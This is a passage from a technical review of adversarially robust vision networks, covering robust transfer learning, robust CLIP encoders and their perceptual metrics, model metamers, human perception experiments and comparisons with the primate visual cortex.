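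−⟨β, m⟩ + ε‖β‖

where m is the average of y·x over the task's training examples. The norm is L2 for L2 attacks and L1 for L-infinity attacks.

With L2 attacks, the best β is zero whenever m is shorter than ε. At ε = 2, a task whose average has length 1 drops out, and one with length 5 remains. The learner therefore estimates the shared features from the tasks with the strongest signals. This gives a smaller error if the signals differ greatly in strength and the strong tasks together cover all the shared features. If the signals are about equally strong and have no other special structure, adversarial training brings no gain.

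L-infinity attacks instead remove the coordinates of m that are smaller than ε. This helps if only about s of the p input coordinates carry signal. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one term of the error falls from √(p/(nT)) to √(s²/(nT)), where n is the size of the smallest source dataset. With p = 10,000, that term becomes five times smaller if s = 20 but does not shrink if s = 100.

Deng and colleagues also pretrained ResNet-18 models on a tenth of ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.0% with standard training and 82.8% with adversarial training. This confirms the benefit but does not test the theory's conditions, because the researchers did not vary the strength or sparsity of the signals. Those conditions may still help explain the failures on birds and dogs. If only weak signals contain the details that distinguish species or breeds, a learner that discards weak signals will lose those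 details.

### Whether robustness transfers as well

A robust source network can improve accuracy on a new task without making the new classifier robust. Terzi and colleagues prove that adding a linear classifier to fixed features cannot increase the Fisher information about the input. This limits the classifier's sensitivity but does not guarantee high accuracy under attack, which also depends on how well the features separate the new classes.

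Training the full network on unmodified images does nothing to keep it robust. Utrera and colleagues cite a study by Ali Shafahi and colleagues that found networks lose robustness as more layers are fine-tuned. The same study found that robust ImageNet networks transferred less accurately to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than standard ones. Utrera and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the study's use of an L-infinity limit. That can't be the whole reason, because Salman and colleagues also found gains on both datasets with L-infinity training.

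Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, mainly studied robustness to common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, rather than adversarial robustness. Their robust networks were ResNet-50s trained on artificially altered images. With frozen features, noise lowered the object detection score by 36% for the standard network and by 16% for the best robust one. After full-network training, the robust ResNets kept some advantage in detection and segmentation, but a Swin Transformer without any robust training did better. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 was the most robust. Yamada and Otani also conclude that adversarially trained networks do not transfer their robustness to downstream tasks.

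*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports a more favourable result for fixed features. It compares supervised ResNets with ones pretrained without labels. Networks that were more vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also more vulnerable after linear transfer. For MoCoV3, a self-supervised method, one type of attack reduced performance by 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the transfer tasks.

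### Large pretrained encoders

The accuracy gains reported in 2020 and 2021 came from convolutional networks pretrained on labelled images. Developers now often start from much larger encoders, which learn from images alone or, like CLIP, from images paired with text. None of the studies above compares robustly pretrained networks with these encoders on the same target tasks, so they don't show whether robust pretraining still helps. Their target datasets also contain no medical or satellite images, for which labels are often scarce.

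The older results suggest that robust representations may help on tasks with few labels, coarse images or content unlike the pretraining data. But large encoders learn from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, so fewer tasks may be unfamiliar to them. Recent work also makes these existing encoders robust. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on adversarial images paired with text from the web.

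## Aligned gradients in robust CLIP and vision-language encoders

CLIP can compare a picture with any sentence, so its gradients can point towards a whole description instead of one class from a fixed list. It consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn a picture x and a text t into vectors of the same length (embeddings). Its developers trained both encoders on 400 million images with captions, so that matching pairs would have similar embeddings and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

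s(x, t) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t) )

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and selecting the most similar description. The gradient of the similarity s(x, t) between image x and text t, taken with respect to the pixels, then replaces the gradient of a class score. It is perceptually aligned if changing the image along it adds what the text describes.

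### Three ways of making the image encoder robust

Standard CLIP models have almost no adversarial robustness. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, a standard model classified 71.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but none under an L-infinity attack of 2/255. Three methods make the image encoder more robust by fine-tuning it while keeping the text encoder fixed.

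TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced, uses labelled images. If tₖ describes class k and y is the correct class, it minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp s(x + δ, t_y) / Σₖ exp s(x + δ, tₖ) )

This is ordinary adversarial training with similarities in place of class scores.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs neither labels nor text. It minimises the average of

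max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder. If this distance never exceeds r, an attack can change the embedding's inner product with any vector of length 1 by at most r. FARE therefore limits how far an image can move relative to every possible description, while TeCoA's loss involves only the descriptions of the training classes. A FARE encoder can also replace the original in a larger system without retraining the rest.

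Contrastive adversarial training uses whole captions. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) attacked each image to make it less similar to its own caption, then trained the encoder to match the attacked image with that caption. They used an L2 limit of 1.5 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, or an average change of about 1/255 per pixel value. They chose a small limit because they wanted aligned gradients, not high robustness, and feared that stronger training would erase much of what CLIP had learned. They relied on Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that weak adversarial training is enough to align a classifier's gradients.

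### Generating pictures from a description

Ganz and Elad compared CLIP gradients on photographs and cartoons, judging them by eye. Standard CLIP's gradients showed no features related to the text, only a blocky pattern from the patches of its vision transformer. Randomized smoothing removed the blocks and improved alignment somewhat, and adversarial training improved it further.

Ganz and Elad got quantitative results from a drawing task using CLIPDraw, an existing program that adjusts a set of curves until the drawing's embedding is similar to that of a text prompt. CLIPDraw normally averages the gradient over randomly altered copies of the drawing, because otherwise the result is often unrecognisable. Ganz and Elad ran it on 100 prompts with and without these copies, then used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to its prompt. Chance accuracy was 1%.

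| Encoder guiding the drawing | Altered copies | Right prompt, ConvNeXt judge | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| Standard CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Adversarial training helped in both settings, but the altered copies helped more. Standard CLIP with copies did better than CLIPAG without them.

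The same researchers also generated images by changing pixels directly, without a generator. They drew thousands of blurry colour patterns from a simple statistical model of small photographs and chose the one that best matched the text. They then followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, averaging it over altered copies of the image. The images had an FID of 42.3 on COCO captions, compared with 27.5 for the first DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE, both dedicated generators. CLIPAG tended to produce colourful, cartoon-like pictures, which the researchers suspect raised the FID. Some pictures also contained attempts to spell words from the caption, such as "fiesta", which raise the similarity to the text without showing the scene.

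CLIPAG's images matched their captions well, scoring 34.7 with another CLIP model, compared with 33.2 for CogView, a much larger generator. This comparison gives CLIPAG an advantage, because its search maximises almost the same quantity.

### Training CLIP on its own generated images

The altered copies make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the encoder's gradients. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, measured this dependence and tried to remove it. Their method, CLIP-JEM, applies the idea of a joint energy-based model to captions and treats −s(x, t) as the energy of an image-text pair. Each training step has three parts:

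1. Start from random pixels and change them over 50 steps to make the image more similar to a caption.
2. Mix the resulting images with real ones, and train the encoder to give each caption's real image the highest similarity.
3. Add the contrastive adversarial loss from CLIPAG, with an L2 limit of 3.

The second part compares how similar one caption is to each of several images. Adding the same function of the image to the similarities for all captions would therefore change its loss, whereas a classifier's cross-entropy loss doesn't change when the same function of the image is added to all class logits.

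| Model | Size of image encoder | Altered copies when generating | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 82.0 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | Yes | 47.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 26.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | 846 million | No | 23.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | No | 34.8 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88 million | No | 68.3 |

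With the same architecture and training settings, the energy loss improved FID far more than the altered copies did. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B also did much better than a vision transformer of the same size, whose images contained a visible grid. The two models were pretrained differently, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

On T2I-CompBench, which tests whether images combine objects and attributes as the text requires, the largest CLIP-JEM model averaged 0.400, compared with 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2, an older diffusion model, and 0.414 for the best method built on it. CLIP-JEM was good at giving objects the right colours, shapes and textures, but poor at spatial relations (0.084, against 0.134 for Stable Diffusion 2). Ganz and Elad attribute this weakness to CLIP itself.

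These results are weaker evidence that the gradient is a score. The paper defines the probability of a pair as proportional to exp s(x, t), where s lies between −1 and 1. Under this definition, no pair could be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as any other, although a scale factor like the one in CLIP's own training would widen this range. The search also increases similarity instead of drawing samples in proportion to their probability. Images for the same caption looked alike, and the researchers list this lack of variety as a limitation. The energy loss is easier to justify as a way to correct the unrealistic images that the encoder's own gradients produce.

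Adversarial training still seems to be necessary. In a short trial, the energy loss alone produced nothing meaningful, the adversarial loss alone produced meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and combining the two worked best. The trial covered only 16 captions and an early stage of training, so it does not show whether the energy loss alone would work with more training.

### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

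The distance between two image embeddings can serve as a perceptual metric, a measure of how different two images look to people. Researchers test such metrics by showing people a reference image and two alternatives and asking which alternative is more similar to the reference. A metric's accuracy is how often it agrees with people's choices, and random guessing gives 50%.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* used two datasets of this kind. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects. BAPPS contains small image patches with distortions such as blur. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP encoders on ImageNet with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 4/255, then attacked the reference images within the same limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their ConvNeXt-B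 encoders and for three dedicated metrics.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
| DreamSim, three encoders tuned on NIGHTS | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
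| LipSim, a 1-Lipschitz network tuned on NIGHTS | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| R-LPIPS, a robust LPIPS trained on BAPPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |

Robust fine-tuning improved agreement with people even on unmodified images, where it usually lowers accuracy. FARE's gain must come from the attacks and not from training on more images, because without attacks its loss would be zero for the original encoder and training would leave the encoder unchanged. TeCoA's result is less informative because TeCoA also uses labels, which could account for part of its gain. Familiarity with ImageNet classes doesn't explain FARE's improvement either, since FARE raised accuracy by 3.5 points on NIGHTS images generated from those classes and by 3.2 points on the others.

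The researchers suspect that robust training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and so gives more weight to those that people use. This advantage has limits. After tuning on human judgements from NIGHTS, the standard and robust encoders were equally accurate on unmodified NIGHTS images. On BAPPS, an attack could still reverse most of the robust metrics' correct answers.

The advantage also nearly vanished on THINGS, a task that depends more on categories, in which people choose the odd one out among three pictures of objects. Standard CLIP matched their choices 50.7% of the time, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%, where guessing would give 33%. Robust training thus seems to help models match human judgments of how pictures look more than judgments of what kinds of objects they show.

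### Recovering pictures from embeddings and text

The same study inverted the embeddings by gradient search. The researchers started from a nearly uniform grey image and changed its pixels over 500 steps to make its embedding match a photograph's. The result looked like noise with standard CLIP, but with the robust versions it showed the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering, although the embedding had only 640 numbers. Different random starts mainly produced shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene.

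To check these impressions, the researchers inverted 100 COCO photographs and compared the results with the originals in other encoders. One was DINO, which learned from images alone:

| Encoder inverted | Similarity to the original, standard CLIP | Similarity to the original, DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Inverting standard CLIP produced images whose embeddings match the original's almost perfectly in that encoder but poorly in DINO. Images produced by inverting the robust encoders match the original less closely in standard CLIP but much more closely in DINO. Since DINO is also a standard encoder, the closer match does not depend on using a robust encoder to measure similarity.

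When the search started from a sentence instead of an image embedding, robust CLIP produced recognisable features of what the text described, including famous paintings and public figures, while standard CLIP again produced mostly noise. Pictures from text were less realistic than those from image embeddings. The researchers suspect this is because CLIP places images and texts in somewhat separate regions of the shared space.

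Fort and Whitaker got coherent pictures from standard CLIP but did not show how much robustness would improve them. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* partly answers this by comparing pictures from standard and robust CLIP. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 32 altered copies, both produced interpretable pictures, but those from the robust versions were clearer and had less fine noise. The researchers compared the pictures by eye and did not use Fort and Whitaker's image components of different sizes.

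### What alignment can mean for text

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a letter can't become slightly more like another letter. Text encoders represent each word or word fragment i by a vector eᵢ, so one can compute the gradient of a loss L with respect to that vector. It estimates the effect of replacing fragment i with fragment j as

(eⱼ − eᵢ) · ∇L

This estimate is reliable only for small steps, and eᵢ and eⱼ may be far apart. The points between them are not text, so following the gradient continuously, as one does with pixels, doesn't produce a sequence of readable sentences.

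A more practical definition uses inversion, which starts with only a sentence's embedding and searches for text that has the same embedding. A text encoder is aligned in this sense if the search returns the original words rather than an unrelated string.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made CLIP's text encoder robust by adapting FARE's loss. Their threat model limits the number of characters that an attacker may insert, delete or replace. During training, they attacked each sentence as follows:

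1. Put a space in place of the character at each of 50 random positions, one at a time, and keep the position that moves the embedding furthest from the original.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the one that moves it furthest.

The researchers also excluded changes that create new English words. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and the loss would then push the encoder to give both words the same embedding. Training without this rule lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the text encoder supplies the class descriptions, from 74.7% to 65.5%. Accuracy fell much less with the rule.

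When sorting news stories by topic, a ViT-L/14 model's accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random changes alone gave about half this gain. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report that direct optimisation recovered more of the original sentence from the robust encoder's embeddings. This parallels the result for images, but the threat model is much narrower than human understanding of language. It requires the encoder to tolerate typing errors, but not to give similar embeddings to differently worded sentences with the same meaning.

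### Effects on larger systems

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, pass the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that Schlarmann and colleagues made such models more robust by replacing only the image encoder with a FARE version, and that performance on unmodified images fell only slightly. TeCoA encoders reduced that performance more. Stable Diffusion generated better images with a robust text encoder when attackers had altered characters in the prompt.

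Content filters also benefit from robust CLIP encoders. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* tested a filter that labels an image by finding the most similar one in a labelled collection. With standard CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of pornographic images, but only 4.2% after an attack of 8/255 had made them resemble safe ones. With FARE, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after. TeCoA resisted the attack almost as well (70.4%) but recognised only 79.0% of the unmodified images.

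For classification by text descriptions, both methods had a considerable cost. The table gives accuracy for the ConvNeXt-B encoders, with attacks of 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 62.6% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

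TeCoA lost less accuracy than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, and more on the other datasets. This fits their training losses, since FARE's is designed to preserve the whole embedding.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to two larger image encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, with image perturbations of up to 2/255. Making only the image encoder or only the text encoder robust did not protect against changes to the other's input, so they had to fine-tune both to withstand both kinds of change. *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which uses text from the web, is closer to CLIPAG's training on captions than to TeCoA or FARE.

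## Whether people recognise what robust networks recognise

Several research groups have shown people images made with robust networks and asked what they see. The answers depend heavily on the starting image. People often report the target class when researchers alter a photograph along a robust network's gradient. But if researchers start from noise and stop as soon as a network assigns high confidence to a class, people usually cannot recognise the result, even with most robust networks.

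### The metamer test

A classifier has to ignore many differences between images, such as where in the picture a dog stands. Its invariances are the changes to an image that leave its internal activations the same. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer. If people can't recognise the object in the metamer, the network has an invariance that human vision lacks.

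Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made metamers with essentially the same search that Engstrom and colleagues used for feature inversion, starting from white noise and running for 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's much more closely than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original.

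Participants named the object rather than judging whether the two images looked identical. People can notice differences unrelated to an object's category, so a network could capture human object recognition and still fail the stricter test of producing images that look identical to people. Passing the naming test proves little by itself, since a model that copied its input unchanged would pass without recognising anything.

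Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then picked one of 16 icons, such as an aeroplane, a bear or a knife. The images came from 400 ImageNet photographs, and each participant saw only one version of each photograph. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones. People's errors on these late metamers showed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two networks trained on Stylized ImageNet. The Stylized ImageNet results suggest that a preference for texture over shape does not explain the mismatch between people and networks.

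Feather and colleagues found the same decline in two networks for speech. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

### What adversarial training changes

Metamers from adversarially trained vision networks were more recognisable than those from standard networks in every comparison. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give this benefit. This is consistent with the results on randomized smoothing, which used far stronger noise. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the noise that Kaur and colleagues used has a typical L2 length of about 194, compared with a usual limit of 3 on perturbations in adversarial training.

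Penalising unsmooth images during the search also made a standard network's metamers more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Choosing from 16 options makes people's performance look better than it is, because they can rule out some options even when an image is severely distorted.

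For the speech networks, the researchers applied the attacks either to the sound wave or to a cochleagram, which represents the sound's frequencies over time much as the inner ear does. Attacks on the sound wave made metamers more recognisable in four of five cases, and attacks on the cochleagram increased recognisability more.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability were correlated across 26 vision networks (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship.

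Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, to prevent false patterns, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much more recognisable to people. Robust accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate whether a network shares human invariances.

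### Invariances peculiar to one network

The researchers tested each network's metamers on the other networks, which largely recognised the same ones that people did. The correlation was strong across 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of speech networks. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from invariances specific to individual networks. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well, which suggests that it removes some of these invariances.

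Individual people might have peculiar invariances of their own, in which case the mismatch would be normal for any recognition system. Nobody can test this directly, because making metamers requires access to a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so they are avoidable.

If the peculiarities of individual networks make these images hard to recognise, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise, because it can differ from the photograph only in ways that all of them ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search for a matching image, and matching layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of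 each network's depth.

At the last of these layers, a set of four standard convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, while single networks did not. Sets of robust networks produced natural-looking images that resembled reconstructions of the original photograph. Four standard vision transformers together, however, did not produce recognisable images, and four robust ones produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognisability.

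These scores came from classifiers, not from people. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found is a reason to expect people to agree, but they measured it on metamers of single networks. A layer 80% of the way through a network also comes before the final layers, where people had done worst.

### Robust features and peripheral vision

People see much less detail at the edge of their field of view than at the centre. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether robust networks discard similar information. They altered noise images until their penultimate-layer features matched those of photographs, using either a standard or an L2-robust ResNet-50. They then showed the resulting images to 12 people who kept their eyes on a central point.

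In the first task, participants saw three images one after another, away from the centre, for 100 milliseconds each, and picked the odd one out. In the second, they saw an image at the centre for 100 milliseconds, then chose which of two images at the sides matched it. Some trials compared a photograph with a synthetic version, and others compared two synthetic versions of the same photograph.

People distinguished the standard network's images from the photographs almost perfectly at every angle from the point of gaze. With the robust network's images, accuracy fell as the angle increased, approaching chance slightly above 30 degrees. At a distance of one metre, 30 degrees is about 58 centimetres to the side. Accuracy fell similarly for texforms, which are synthetic images based on an existing model of peripheral vision. Texforms keep a photograph's rough layout and local texture.

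Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture some of what peripheral vision computes, but part of the similarity to texforms comes from the design, because they tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust network's images. The standard network's images are also a weak comparison, since they look like noise and are easy to tell from a photograph at any angle from the centre of gaze. Any distortion that preserves the coarse layout might become invisible far enough from the centre, so a simple blur would have been a useful control.

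### Small changes that alter what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used large adversarial attacks like those of Tsipras and colleagues, but had independent viewers judge the results. They altered photographs with PGD, guided by ResNet-50 networks with either standard training or L2 adversarial training at limits of 1, 3 and 10. In total, 119 people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet.

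The L2 length of the alterations went up to 30 in the main experiments. Random changes of that length hardly affect what people report, and two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. At a length of 30, the results were:

- Untargeted changes guided by the network trained at a limit of 3 made about 90% of reports differ from the original category.
- Targeted changes guided by the networks trained at 3 or 10 led people to report the chosen category about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 11%.
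- Targeted changes guided by the standard network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category up to the same limit.

The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. The robust networks were still more sensitive than people, who needed changes about twice as large for the same rate of errors. Because the researchers could not design an attack directly against a human brain, they made this comparison using a second robust network with the same kind of training. Changes made using the network trained at a limit of 1 were much less effective at guiding people's reports than those made using the network trained at 3, so weak adversarial training was not enough here.

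The targeted changes also worked from other starting points. People reported the chosen category for 51% of altered animal pictures from outside ImageNet, 55% of arbitrary pictures from the internet and 70% of images that started as random noise. The figure may be higher for noise because it contains no other object for people to recognise. But Gaziv and colleagues note that images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

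They take the results as evidence that human perception is much less stable than researchers had assumed, with "wormholes" leading from any picture to other categories. But people may instead have simply described what the altered images showed. A length of 30 changes each pixel value by an average of about 8% of its range, or 20 brightness levels out of 255, which is enough to draw visible features. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse. Participants also had to choose one of the nine categories, so they could not answer that a picture looked like a dog with some features of a bird. On either interpretation, the gradients added features that independent viewers could recognise.

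*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same technique can help people name an image's correct category by strengthening its true class. The paper's networks could also predict what proportion of people would classify a given image correctly. The researchers combined the two findings in a teaching method that selects images by predicted difficulty and enhances them for beginners.

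In their experiments, this improved people's later accuracy on similar-looking natural categories, microscope images of tissue, and magnified photographs of skin. The improvement on medical images suggests that the useful features are not limited to everyday objects. But because the method combines selection with enhancement, its overall benefit does not measure how much the altered pixels contribute.

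### How widely the accepted images vary

The experiments with photographs examine only a small part of what a network accepts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines the whole set of images x to which a network assigns a class c with high confidence:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

To sample from this set, the researchers start from random pixel values and follow the gradient of log p(c | x) until the probability passes 0.9. They then use two methods to estimate how many dimensions the samples span.

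The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ along the principal directions of the samples:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. If one direction has a variance of 10 and ten others have a variance of 1, the ratio is 400/110, or about 3.6, because the largest variance dominates.

The second estimate infers the dimension d of a surface from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each sample and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds m is m^(−d), so the second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first in 83% of cases when d = 2, but in only 15% when d = 20. In high dimensions this method underestimates d unless it has an enormous number of samples, so the larger figures are lower bounds.

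| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural bedroom and similar scenes, 224 by 224 pixels | about 20 | about 45 |
| Accepted by CLIP for such scenes | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

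CLIP gave similar figures for a meaningless string of letters and for real descriptions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose.

Recognisable samples were rare. None of the examples shown from a network with 43% robust accuracy were recognisable, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The researchers judged these images by eye.

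They propose that the high dimension causes adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to reach it. They support this with a calculation for a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, whose expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

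In their CIFAR-sized example, this distance falls from about 500 to 50 as d grows. In real networks too, the lower the measured dimension, the farther the search had to move from random noise.

The calculation shows how dimension could affect robustness, but the evidence from real networks is a correlation, and robustness could instead be what lowers the dimension. A robust network's output changes slowly, so the search has to alter the noise a lot to reach 90% confidence. Large alterations that add similar features to every sample concentrate the variance in fewer directions and so lower the participation ratio. A stronger test would be to train networks specifically to reduce the dimension and then measure whether they became more robust.

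The sampling method also affects the estimates. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the standard network's samples. The standard network's figure therefore mainly shows that the search barely had to change the noise. This is still a striking failure of the network, but it reveals little about the shape of the accepted set. The estimates measure how widely the samples vary, not the set's dimension in the strict mathematical sense, which is the full 3,072 for every network here, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9.

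The comparison with natural images may also exaggerate the gap between networks and people. People recognise drawings, blurred pictures and photographs with added noise, so the images they accept as dogs vary much more than the dog photographs in CIFAR-10. The thresholds are also high. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, they typically give that class a probability of only 0.6–0.7, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes many real images. The researchers required a similarity of 0.6 for CLIP, but a photograph and a simple description of it typically reach only about 0.3. These objections affect the size of the gap, but not the finding that networks confidently classify images in which people see only noise.

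### How gradients can be readable when most accepted images are not

A simple classifier shows that the two findings are compatible. Suppose one coordinate, s, measures how much dog-like structure an image contains, 3,000 others describe fine noise, and the score for "dog" depends only on s. The gradient of that score points along s at every image, so following it always adds dog-like structure. But the classifier labels every image with a large enough s as "dog", whatever the other 3,000 values are. Raising s in a clean photograph gives a picture of a dog, while raising it in random noise adds the same structure but leaves all the noise.

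A network that ignores noise has a cleaner gradient near photographs, as in the off-manifold account, but it also can't reject an image for being noisy. Real robust networks do respond to some noise, as shown by the fact that their samples span far fewer dimensions than those of standard networks.

Differences between the search procedures widen the contrast. The search that produces samples from noise stops at 90% confidence, when the class's features may still be faint. Gaziv and colleagues fixed a limit on the size of the change and ran up to 2,000 steps within it, which can add much stronger features. Metamers also start from noise, but they have to match all the activations in a layer rather than one class probability, which leaves less room for arbitrary content. This may be why metamers of adversarially trained networks are often partly recognisable when samples that only have to reach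 a class probability are not.

The studies also used different images and types of training. Gaziv and colleagues used L2-robust networks on large photographs, while the 18 networks classified 32-by-32-pixel images and were ranked by L-infinity robustness. A direct comparison would use the same robust network to search from photographs and from noise, continue both searches until the network reached the same confidence, and ask people to name the resulting images.

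## Robust networks as models of the primate visual cortex

Recordings from monkeys' brains let researchers compare networks with the stages of visual processing that come before naming an object. Information about objects passes through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It starts in the primary visual cortex (V1), whose neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond mainly to faces, hands or particular objects. Robust networks predict V1 recordings better than standard networks do. The evidence for IT is more mixed. In the one monkey whose sensitivity to small image changes was tested directly, individual IT sites were at least as sensitive as the units of robust networks.

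### How researchers measure neural predictivity

Neural predictivity is how well a model's features predict the responses of neurons to the same images. Researchers usually measure it as follows:

1. Show a monkey many images, several times each, and count the spikes (electrical pulses) of each neuron shortly after an image appears.
2. Give the same images to the network and store the activations of one layer.
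3. Using some of the images, fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activations.
4. Predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the actual responses.
5. Correct the correlation for noise in the recordings, then repeat the procedure for other layers and keep the best one.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, applied this to existing recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques, covering 6,250 natural and synthetic images. A layer can have more activations than there are images, so they used partial least squares, a regression that first combines the activations into a small number of components related to the neurons' responses.

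The noise correction is necessary because a neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image. Let r be the correlation between predictions and responses, and let c be the neuron's reliability, which is the correlation between its average responses in separate sets of trials. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = r / √c

The median reliability in Kong and colleagues' data was 0.43. For a neuron with this reliability, even a perfect model would reach a raw correlation of only about 0.65, and correcting for reliability would raise a raw correlation of 0.40 to 0.61.

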